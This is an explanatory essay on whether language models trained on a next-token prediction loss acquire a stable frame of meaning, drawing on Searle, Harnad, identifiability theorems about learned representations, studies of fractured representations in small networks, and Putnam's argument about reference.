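# Does training on a statistical objective give AI models a stable frame of meaning?

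## The claim and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are built on such networks. Developers start with random parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes) and adjust them until the network's probabilities fit a vast body of human writing well. This is training on a statistical objective, a target that measures only how well a model's probabilities fit data.

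A statistical training objective has no term for meaning. Some critics infer that nothing in the finished model fixes what its words and internal states mean, and that its reasoning must therefore be unreliable. In their view, the model lacks a semantic frame, a set of reference points and relations that allows a word or an internal state to have a meaning. A map's legend, scale and north arrow provide such a frame. Without them, the same lines could represent many different places. The question matters outside philosophy because people now rely on these systems for long chains of reasoning and give them goals in ordinary words.

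### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, a set of lecture slides, uses the context "Thanks for all the" and asks how probable "fish" is as the next word. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only three candidates and that a half-trained model gives them these invented probabilities:

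| Next token | Model's probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fish | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| help | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| gravel | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for "fish" therefore gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The training procedure computes this loss and how a small change in each parameter would affect it, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model later gives "fish" a probability of 0.8, the loss drops to 0.22.

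The same context can continue in different ways, so training aims for a low average loss. If "help" follows this context 70% of the time, "fish" 20% and "gravel" 10%, the model in the table has an average loss of about 1.01. A model whose probabilities exactly matched those frequencies would have a loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. The calculation uses no information about what fish are. If someone shuffled the numbers assigned to all the tokens, in the vocabulary and throughout the training text, a model with its tables reordered to match would get exactly the same loss.

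### From token to vector and back

The network is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce as the standard architecture for large language models. The embedding, a table with one row per token, turns the last token of the example, "the", into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of that position's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions (here "Thanks", "for" and "all"), and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the stream.

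By the last layer, the vector that began as "the" must contain whatever the network has computed about what comes next. A second table, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of its input at that point. If models have meanings at all, the place to look for them is in these vectors and their effects on later layers. Single numbers in a vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers look for directions, which are lines in the space of possible vectors along which some property appears to vary. To find a candidate direction for truth, they can average the vectors for a few hundred true sentences and subtract the average for false ones. They can then measure how far a new sentence's vector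 lies along that direction. If this measurement separates true from false sentences on topics left out of the averages, the direction tracks more than topic.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the critics' reasoning comes to this:

1. The training objective scores only the probabilities that a model gives to tokens.
2. No component of the model has the job of fixing what a word or a representation means, or of preserving that meaning.
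3. So the model has no stable semantic frame.
4. So reasoning that the model builds on its words and representations is unreliable.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to plain description, though step 1 fits only pretraining, the long phase in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on sample dialogues and with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. *What Makes Semantics Semantic?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, argues that next-token prediction organises a model's representations without stabilising any meaning, and that meaning becomes stable only when later training attaches better or worse consequences to what the model does. On that view, the argument applies to a model that has only been pretrained, but not to the assistant that people use.

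Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because something absent from the objective, or from the engineers' list of parts, may still be present in the trained system. Matthew Kelly, of Library Management Australia, makes this point in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Kelly argues that calling a language model a pattern matcher names the pressure that shaped it but does not describe the resulting system, much as calling a river "just gravity acting on water" is true but does not explain its drainage system. Kelly borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the representations and procedures it uses to solve it. "Predict the next token" describes only the problem.

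Kelly's evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers have found attention units, called induction heads, that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. No engineer specified these heads; they form abruptly during training because they lower the loss. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, relies on 26 attention heads with seven distinct roles to choose the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. Researchers also extracted more than 4,000 interpretable features from a one-layer network with 512 neurons, including features for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

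This is good evidence that the objective does not fully describe the system. It is weaker evidence that the system has a semantic frame, since a system could have a circuit for copying names and still mean nothing by them. Fluent output does not settle the question either. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) distinguishes text that is plausible because of superficial regularities, such as which words occur together, from text that is plausible because the model has formed abstractions that involve meaning. Statistical learning may produce both, and we cannot tell them apart from the response alone.

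There is another gap between steps 3 and 4. Many inferences are valid because of their form. If every blick is a dax and this is a blick, then this is a dax, whatever the words mean. The inference does need "blick" to keep the same meaning throughout, but that is a much weaker requirement than a frame of meaning that never changes. Even a philosopher who denies that models mean anything can reject step 4. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that meaningful speech requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have, but still allows that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write.

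### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The line of thought is much older than language models. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responds to claims about programs that were given a short story and answered questions about it. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, even though he has everything the program could supply, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

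The most common reply was that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Thirty years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle argued more generally that computation is purely formal, while minds have content.

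Searle's Chinese room obviously resembles next-token prediction, which is why critics still cite it. But it gives them less support than they need, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the argument works, it shows that performance can be excellent without understanding, which, if anything, counts against step 4. Searle's own examples of things that understand nothing include the adding machine, which adds correctly.

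Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself, instead of borrowing their meaning from the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more meaningless strings. Harnad thought learning this way would be difficult but possible for someone who already has a first language, since code-breakers do something similar, and impossible for someone who has none.

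Harnad's proposed solution was grounding, which connects symbols to things outside the system. A "horse" symbol would be connected to a learned detector that picks out, from sensory input, the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. More abstract symbols could then be built from grounded ones. Harnad proposed using a neural network to learn the detectors.

That detail complicates any appeal to Harnad against today's models. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle targeted neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad targeted only symbolic AI. A language model is a neural network, and Harnad held that networks are not symbol systems in his sense. But in his scheme, the network's role is to process sensory input, and a model that learns only from text receives none. His worry therefore still applies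 to such models, but it needs a new argument, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made for language models in 2020.

### Recent versions

Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, makes nearly the whole argument, from missing grounding to brittle reasoning. She adds to Harnad's account the claim that grounding requires stakes. A bacterium that mistakes poison for food may cease to exist, so its signals mean something for it, whereas a language model faces no such risk when it makes a false statement. Part of her evidence was that models had stopped improving on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, but newer models score far higher. Her other main piece of evidence is that models which learn "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A", but that is a narrower point about how training stores facts.

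Kelly, who defends models against the pattern-matching label, also holds a careful version of the critics' view. Kelly's *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* (also 2026) treats training as compression, in which what recurs across many texts ends up in the parameters. The form of a scholarly citation recurs, but the link between a particular citation and the contents of its source does not, so a model can write "Smith (2019) shows that" in the right place and tone without the words leading back to anything in Smith. Kelly accepts that model output is often accurate but argues that it lacks grounding in a special, evidential sense. A court transcript is made from the testimony it records, whereas the process that produces a model's claim never passes through the evidence for it. Scale improves accuracy and makes the citations more convincing without supplying that link, a limit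 Kelly calls the Grounding Ceiling. Systems that look up documents can supply it, but Kelly credits the search component for this.

This seems too strong as a claim about lost information, because many texts repeat what a much-cited paper found, and a model can learn it from them. Kelly responds that a real pointer exists only where someone has read the source and cited it on that basis. This preserves the law but makes it close to true by definition, and a student who correctly remembers from a lecture what Smith found would arguably fail the same test. Kelly also says explicitly that the law is compatible with a model's internal states referring to things in the world. The law therefore supports step 3 only for the tie between a claim and its source, not for the meaning of "fish".

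The same paper also suggests, more tentatively, that if a model's behaviour falls into stable modes formed during pretraining, those modes may be too stable for later training to change.

The broadest version of the claim is about semantic drift. It starts from the premise that no word has a fixed true meaning, for people or machines, and that meanings change whenever speakers use them. Human language stays stable enough because people have bodies that interact with the physical world, other speakers object, misunderstandings have consequences, and goals give speech a direction. On this view, language models lack these constraints, so what looks like understanding is a model following associations that repetition has strengthened, and researchers who label its internal features may be naming patterns in the drift.

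The premise about human language is sound, but listing the checks on drift that models lack is not enough to support the conclusion, because models learn from text written by people who had those checks. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accordingly frames the issue as whether a system produced by optimisation can inherit and stabilise patterns of reference established by human practice. The drift account also includes no measurement of how far anything drifts, or under what conditions.

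### What "stable" could mean

To measure drift, one has to specify what changes while the meaning is supposed to stay the same. A developer could retrain the same architecture from different random parameters and check whether "fish" has the same relations to "river" and "gill" in both models. Within one model, a direction that separates true from false sentences at layer 10 may not separate them at layer 30. The sense in which a model uses a word can change over a long conversation. Further training can also alter what a representation does, even if the model still uses the word in familiar ways. Stability across training runs, across layers, within a conversation and under further training are separate properties, and a model could have any of them without the others.

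"The same" is also ambiguous. Two models may group the same concepts together (their relational structure) but place them at different distances from one another (their metric geometry), just as a subway diagram and a street map show the stations in the same order but with different spacing.

Stability is also different from grounding. The entries in Harnad's dictionary never change, and the relations among its words, which philosophers would count towards their conceptual role, are all in place. But the dictionary gives the learner no way to connect the words to the things they are about, which is the relation called reference. Evidence that a model's concepts keep their relations under retraining would answer the objection that its meanings are unstable, but not the objection that they are ungrounded.

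Perfectly fixed meanings would be the wrong standard for a model, because human words do not meet it. "Meat" once meant food of any kind. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes that "tree" can mean different things to a forester, a genealogist and a computer scientist. All three can still reason well if each keeps to one sense throughout an argument and notices when someone else is using another. A model whose vector for "tree" changes when the context moves from timber to data structures is, in this respect, doing what a competent speaker does.

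## What a prediction loss fixes and what it leaves free

The training loss does not measure meaning, but it constrains the vectors from which a model computes its probabilities. How tightly it constrains them is largely a mathematical question. Two models that make exactly the same predictions must share a good deal of structure at their last layer, but if their predictions differ even slightly, that structure can differ far more than one might expect.

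### From word counts to vectors

The idea that a word's surroundings carry information about its meaning is older than neural language models. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings also differ in distribution, the set of words that occur around them. "Oculist" occurs in nearly the same sentences as "eye-doctor" but shares fewer with "lawyer." In 1957, J. R. Firth similarly wrote that you know a word by the company it keeps.

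To turn this into numbers, one counts. Suppose a tiny invented corpus yields 50 pairs of a word and a neighbouring word:

| Word | near "grilled" | near "river" | near "path" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| salmon | 12 (0.41) | 6 (0) | 2 (−1.10) | 20 |
| trout | 6 (0.41) | 3 (0) | 1 (−1.10) | 10 |
| gravel | 2 (−1.39) | 6 (0) | 12 (0.69) | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

The numbers in brackets are the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

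PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

"Salmon" and "grilled" make up 12 of the 50 pairs, a share of 0.24. Each word appears in 20 of the 50, so the share expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.41. "Trout" is half as frequent as "salmon" but has identical PMI values, because the two words occur with the same words in the same proportions.

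Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, never computes such a table. It learns one vector for each word and a second vector for each word in its role as a neighbour, and it adjusts them until they distinguish real pairs from random ones, with k random pairs for every real pair. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the vectors are long enough, the best solution satisfies

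w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

where w · c is the dot product: multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the results. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises the PMI table, shifted by a constant. It finds two smaller tables whose products reproduce the large one. (With shorter vectors, as in practice, the fit is only approximate.)

For the invented corpus and k = 1, two numbers per word are enough. Every product matches the table if "salmon" and "trout" have the vector (1, 0), "gravel" has (0, 1), and the neighbours "grilled", "river" and "path" have (0.41, −1.39), (0, 0) and (−1.10, 0.69). "Salmon" and "trout" share a vector only because of the words that appeared near them.

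But the counts determine only the products, not the angle between "salmon" and "gravel". "Gravel" could have the vector (1, 1), at 45 degrees to "salmon" instead of 90, if the vectors for "grilled" and "path" changed to keep the products the same.

### Different vectors, same predictions

A transformer's last step has the same form. Write f(x) for the final vector that the network computes for a context x, and g(y) for the unembedding's vector for token y. The score of y is their dot product, and the softmax gives

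p(y | x) is proportional to exp( f(x) · g(y) )

If a context has f = (1, 2) and the only two tokens have g(a) = (1, 0) and g(b) = (1, 1), the scores are 1 for a and 3 for b. Their probabilities are then 0.12 and 0.88.

Doubling the first number in f and halving the second gives (2, 1). Doing the reverse to the tokens gives (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). The scores are still 1 and 3, but the cosine between the two tokens, a standard measure of how similar two vectors are (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), drops from 0.71 to 0.24. Someone who used cosine to judge how closely the model associates a with b would get quite different answers from two models that make the same predictions on any text.

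Applying any invertible matrix to f for every context, and the compensating matrix to g for every token, also leaves the predictions unchanged. So the loss cannot fix the vectors' angles or lengths. The important question is whether it leaves anything else open.

### What exactly equal predictions imply

A model's output probabilities mostly determine its last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give the same probabilities for every context, and their tokens are varied enough, a single invertible matrix A turns one model's final vectors into the other's, so that f(x) = A f′(x) for every context x. A second matrix does the same for the token vectors. This is called an identifiability theorem because it establishes how far a model's output distribution determines its internals.

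The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens, a and b, in the same context x. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, and its logarithm is f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). If all probabilities are the same in the two models, this number is also the same for every context and every pair of tokens. When the vectors have M entries, M suitable pairs of tokens give M linear equations linking f(x) to f′(x), and solving them yields A. The same A works for all contexts because the coefficients in these equations depend only on the token vectors.

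"Varied enough" refers to the diversity condition, which requires M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The example above fails this condition because its vectors have two entries but its two tokens supply only one difference, (0, 1). A context vector of (100, 2) would give b the same lead over a as (1, 2) does, so the first entry could be anything. A third token at (0, 0) would add a second independent difference, which would determine the first entry. Real vocabularies are large enough to meet the condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers per vector. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights then make an accidental failure very unlikely.

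They also trained a small word model twice on the same corpus, with only two numbers per vector so that they could plot the results. The two plots looked unrelated until a linear map brought them into close agreement.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models' vectors to have different numbers of entries. They separate the part of a model's space that affects predictions from the part that doesn't, such as the first entry in the two-token example. If two models assign equal probabilities, an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect predictions, while the remaining parts can differ without limit. The part that affects predictions has the same dimension in every model that makes those predictions, so this dimension depends only on the predictions.

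If an invertible linear map can neither create nor destroy a property, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do, which explains the paper's title. One such property is that a linear formula applied to a text's vector can recover the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" Another is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", as it is in many models. Marconato and colleagues show that two such steps are parallel, on the useful part of the space, exactly when the log-ratio of one pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the other's in every context. This parallelism therefore depends only on the probabilities, so models with the same predictions share it.

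| Property of the last-layer vectors | Same in all models with the same predictions? |
| --- | --- |
| A linear probe separates English text from other text | Yes |
| Two steps between tokens are parallel | Yes |
| Two contexts have the same vector | Yes |
| The angle between two tokens' vectors | No |
| The length of a vector, or the distance between two | No |
| Which token's vector is nearest to a given one | No |
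| What a single entry in the vector tracks | No |

(Each "yes" applies to the part of the space that affects predictions.)

In the ideal case, the objective fixes the relational structure fairly tightly but leaves the metric geometry loose. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the objective leaves internal structure entirely unfixed, though the fourth step of a critic's argument may still be open. Lists of nearest neighbours, a popular way to show what a model represents as similar, depend on the loosely fixed metric geometry. Comparing the scores the model assigns to the whole vocabulary in two contexts avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates doesn't affect the scores.

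It is less clear that the fixed structure counts as meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that the steps between meaningless strings of letters and digits could also be parallel. If the structure that models learn looks semantic, that is probably because of regularities in human writing. This structure resembles conceptual role, and the theorems have no bearing on reference.

#### Earlier layers

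The theorems so far cover only the last layer, whose vectors feed directly into the scores, but most of what researchers hope to interpret happens earlier. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the result to middle layers when the later layers distort distances very little, stretching or shrinking small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If two trained networks compute the same outputs, their middle-layer vectors then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The error is zero when there is no distortion, but the guarantee weakens quickly, since the square root is already 0.46 at a distortion of 10%.

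To test this, they trained pairs of small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) on handwritten digits and varied how much the reconstructing half could distort distances. As predicted, less distortion led to closer agreement within each pair. But the condition is hard to check in a large network, and next-token prediction doesn't enforce it.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, and structurally identifiable if it corresponds to the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability needs further assumptions about the world, because every run could produce the same wrong representation.

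### What nearly equal predictions imply

No two trained models have exactly the same probabilities, so in practice it matters whether the result still holds approximately when the probabilities are close. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the loss in excess of the minimum, so training on cross-entropy amounts to reducing it. For the half-trained model in the "Thanks for all the" example, it was 0.21.

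In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions and still have final vectors that no linear map can match.

In a simple version of their construction, the token vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" point north, east, south and west, all with length ρ. Each context has one right answer, and its final vector has length 1 and points at that token. For a "cat" context, the scores are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "truck", and −ρ for "car". A second model swaps the positions of "dog" and "car", along with the contexts that call for them. Both models give the right answer the same probability and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong answers. With ρ = 3, both give "cat" 91% in a "cat" context, but the first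 gives "dog" 4.5% and "car" 0.2%, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13.

As ρ grows, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the most likely output, so the models' disagreement about the other outputs adds less and less to the KL divergence, which is about 0.00007 at ρ = 12. Each model's arrangement stays the same, with "car" directly opposite "cat" in one and at a right angle to it in the other. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map connects the two arrangements.

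In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

How much this matters for language is debatable. The construction needs every context to have one nearly certain answer, but many sentences leave both "cat" and "dog" likely, and in those sentences a model that put "car" in the place of "dog" would have a much higher loss. A bigger worry is that in any given context, most of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens have negligible probability, so errors among them barely affect the loss there. Whether other contexts constrain those tokens depends on how varied the text is.

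The experiment on trained networks is also weaker evidence than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with final vectors of only two numbers. In one run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation measure was just 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.1, which is not small. So the experiment shows that models with similar losses can be organised differently, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly the same predictions. Odd neighbours are also hard to avoid when ten classes have to fit in a plane, and "truck" stayed next to "automobile" in every run.

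#### A distance that does suffice

Closeness does guarantee similar representations if we measure it on log-probabilities, where the difference between one in a million and one in a billion counts as large. The 2025 paper defines such a distance by rescaling each token's log-probabilities, taking the variance of the difference between the models, and keeping the worst case over tokens and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations (where 1 means they share nothing) is at most 2Mε, where M is again the number of entries in each vector. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for M = 2 and tiny for a language model with thousands of entries per vector.

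In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' centred scores. They prove that when this distance is small, the representations must be close to linearly related. They also ask whether a small KL divergence would be enough if no token's probability ever fell below some floor τ. In principle it would, because the squared score distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

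Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on meaning. The researchers trained a "teacher" network to recognise 33 classes of bird and to make visual attributes such as crest colour linearly readable from its final vectors. They then trained student networks to copy the teacher's class predictions. Students trained with KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes recovered the attributes from their vectors only slightly better than chance. The probes did much better on students trained to match the teacher's scores, but even the best of these were 17 percentage points below the teacher.

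So a direction that encodes a concept in one network can be missing from another that does the same job. Someone who finds a "truth direction" in one model can't assume that a copy will have it too. The result is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the students never had to predict anything about crests, whereas a language model has to predict the word "crest" and the colours that come before it.

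### Two ways to draw a skull

The clearest demonstration that a network's outputs do not fully determine its internal organisation comes from networks far smaller than any language model. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Every hidden neuron also has a value at every position, so one can display each neuron as an image too and see how the network builds the picture.

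One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 images, the visitor picked parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' connections and weights to produce the next generation. No one had set the skull as a goal. The researchers then took a network of the same shape, gave it random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the family of methods used to train language models. The two networks' images look identical.

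The two networks have little in common internally. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained one, the images in the hidden layers are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network smears or breaks the picture.

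Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. In the ideal opposite, a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

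The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers examined the main axes of variation instead of single neurons, and when they moved the weights in random directions. The evolved network still changed in coherent ways. These checks were needed because the identifiability theorems make it a serious possibility that the trained network could be just as orderly but in rotated coordinates, which would make individual neurons the wrong thing to look at. The result does not contradict the theorems. Those for the last layer need many output tokens, whereas these networks output three colour values, and the theorem for middle layers requires later layers that preserve distances.

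Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that even when both kinds of network draw a picture perfectly, the difference between them shows up as soon as training resumes. They repeatedly trained each kind on one part of an image, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest. After thirty rounds the evolved skull was still intact, while the face drawn by the SGD network had progressively degraded. The advantage depended on the change suiting the network's organisation. When the target was a large X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds deteriorated badly.

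Their simplest example is the function |x|, which can be built by hand from two units as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and is then correct for every number. Most networks that learn |x| from examples fit the training interval and go wrong outside it. Even a perfectly tidy network could go wrong there, because between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to one tooth of a repeating triangle wave. Both readings are unified and have zero loss, so the data don't determine which is correct.

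#### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured in the same way, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Some of it is uneven performance on tasks that ought to be the same. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures could come from two separate mechanisms or from one that works unreliably on unusual input. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say this does not show whether the underlying fracture was gone or only hidden by more data.

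Studies of models' internal workings are better evidence. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board partly with a large collection of narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. Researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total. Both findings suggest that training often produces overlapping shortcuts where a person would expect one procedure. These shortcuts may still represent the board or the sum correctly. They may make the model less reliable on unfamiliar input, but they don't show that it has no semantic frame.

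The analogy has a weak point. A skull network is trained on one picture, so it gains nothing by using the picture's symmetry. A language model is trained on millions of texts that involve addition and has a limited number of parameters, so one shared procedure should often use fewer of them than many special ones.

### What training adds to the loss

Training produces one of the many models that would fit the data equally well. Which one depends on everything about the process that the loss doesn't specify: the architecture, the model's size, the penalties that developers add, the starting point and the order in which things are learned.

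Adding weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, can fix what the predictions leave free. Suppose the vectors in the earlier example were parameters, as they are in word2vec. The original vectors have a sum of squares of 8 and the stretched ones 9.5, so the original vectors have a lower penalty, although both sets have the same prediction loss. More generally, among all pairs of tables with the same products, those with the smallest sum of squares differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves angles and lengths. In a transformer the effect is less direct, because the network computes f(x) instead of storing it.

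There are signs that training fixes more of the geometry than the loss requires. Marconato and colleagues note that plots of real models' vectors often show neat parallel steps, even though the loss would permit distortions in the unused part of the space large enough to hide them. They suggest that the choice of vector length, the architecture or the training algorithm keeps those distortions small. In experiments with simple classifiers, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks reached more similar representations from one run to the next. Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The best linear map between them left an average error of 13% of the width of the representation space, and the best rotation with uniform scaling left 15%. Allowing the map to stretch the space unevenly therefore reduced the error only slightly, which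 means the angles were largely the same in both runs, although the loss alone does not require this. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't settle whether separately trained models converge in general.

Other influences may push towards disorder. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their evolved and SGD skulls to the sequence in which features appeared. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and the skull last, so each step could reuse the one before. The SGD network was trained directly on the final image. A language model is similarly trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

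SGD is probably not the only cause, as pursuing a single target also seems to contribute. In an earlier experiment, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder worked towards a fixed target image without human breeders, and it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Lehman and Stanley found that a new network trained by gradient descent forgot less when they added a term that rewarded it for matching the distances inside an evolved network, although it still forgot more than the evolved network did.

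For language models, the most important unknown is the effect of very large amounts of data. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as future work, training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually a vast number, to see whether it ever starts to encode symmetry just once for all of them.

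## How words learned from text could refer to things

The relations among a model's words could be fixed without determining what the words refer to. Someone who had read every true sentence about two people called Ann and Bob, but had never met either, might be unable to tell which was which on meeting them. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this kind of doubt into a general argument, which is a problem for any account of how words refer to things, whether a model or a person uses them.

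### Swapping Ann and Bob

Suppose a world contains only two people, Ann, who is tall, and Bob, who isn't. On the usual interpretation, "Ann" names Ann, "Bob" names Bob and "tall" applies to tall people. If we swap the names, so that "Ann" names Bob and "Bob" names Ann, "Ann is tall" becomes false. But it becomes true again if we also let "tall" apply to a person exactly when the *other* person is tall. Since Ann is tall, the word then applies to Bob, whom "Ann" now names.

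| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation | Truth value on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann is tall | Ann is tall | Bob is such that the other person is tall | True |
| Bob is tall | Bob is tall | Ann is such that the other person is tall | False |
| Someone is tall | At least one person is tall | At least one person is such that the other is tall | True |
| Everyone is tall | Both are tall | Each is such that the other is tall | False |

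The two interpretations would still match if people's heights changed. If Ann shrank and Bob grew, "Ann is tall" would become false on both at the same time. So even a complete account of which sentences would be true in which circumstances would fit both interpretations equally well.

The recipe works for any number of objects. It uses any one-to-one rearrangement π of the objects in the world. A name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x). Likewise, a relation that held between x and y now holds between π(x) and π(y). A predicate then applies to what a name stands for exactly when it did before. Words such as "not", "and" and "every" build on those results, so every sentence keeps its truth value. A world of ten named objects has 10!, or 3,628,800, interpretations of this kind.

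Even all the true sentences together couldn't settle what words refer to, so a training corpus, which contains far fewer, can't do it by itself. But Putnam made this argument about people, not machines. The referents of our words could be swapped in a way that leaves everything we believe just as true. Adding the sentence "'Ann' refers to Ann" to our beliefs doesn't help, because the swap can also change what "refers to" means.

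The most popular reply is that causes fix reference. People used "Ann" while looking at Ann, and reinterpreting sentences doesn't change that fact. Putnam objected that a theory about causes is only more sentences, and that its word "causes" can be reinterpreted just as "tall" can. Defenders answer that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of it. This seems right, but they still have to explain which causes count, since events in the speaker's throat also cause a use of "Ann".

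David Lewis suggested instead that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where they can. "Tall" would then refer to being tall rather than to being such that the other person is tall. But someone brought up on the swapped "tall" could define the ordinary property as being such that the other person is "tall" in the swapped sense, and would find ours the contrived one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes Nelson Goodman's version of this puzzle, which uses the invented colour words "grue" and "bleen" to show that which words look simple depends on the words one starts with. Putnam himself concluded that talk of reference makes sense only within a scheme of concepts.

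The argument establishes only that something other than the pattern of true sentences has to fix reference. If it showed that models can't refer, it would also show that people can't. Theories of reference in language models differ mainly over what fixes reference.

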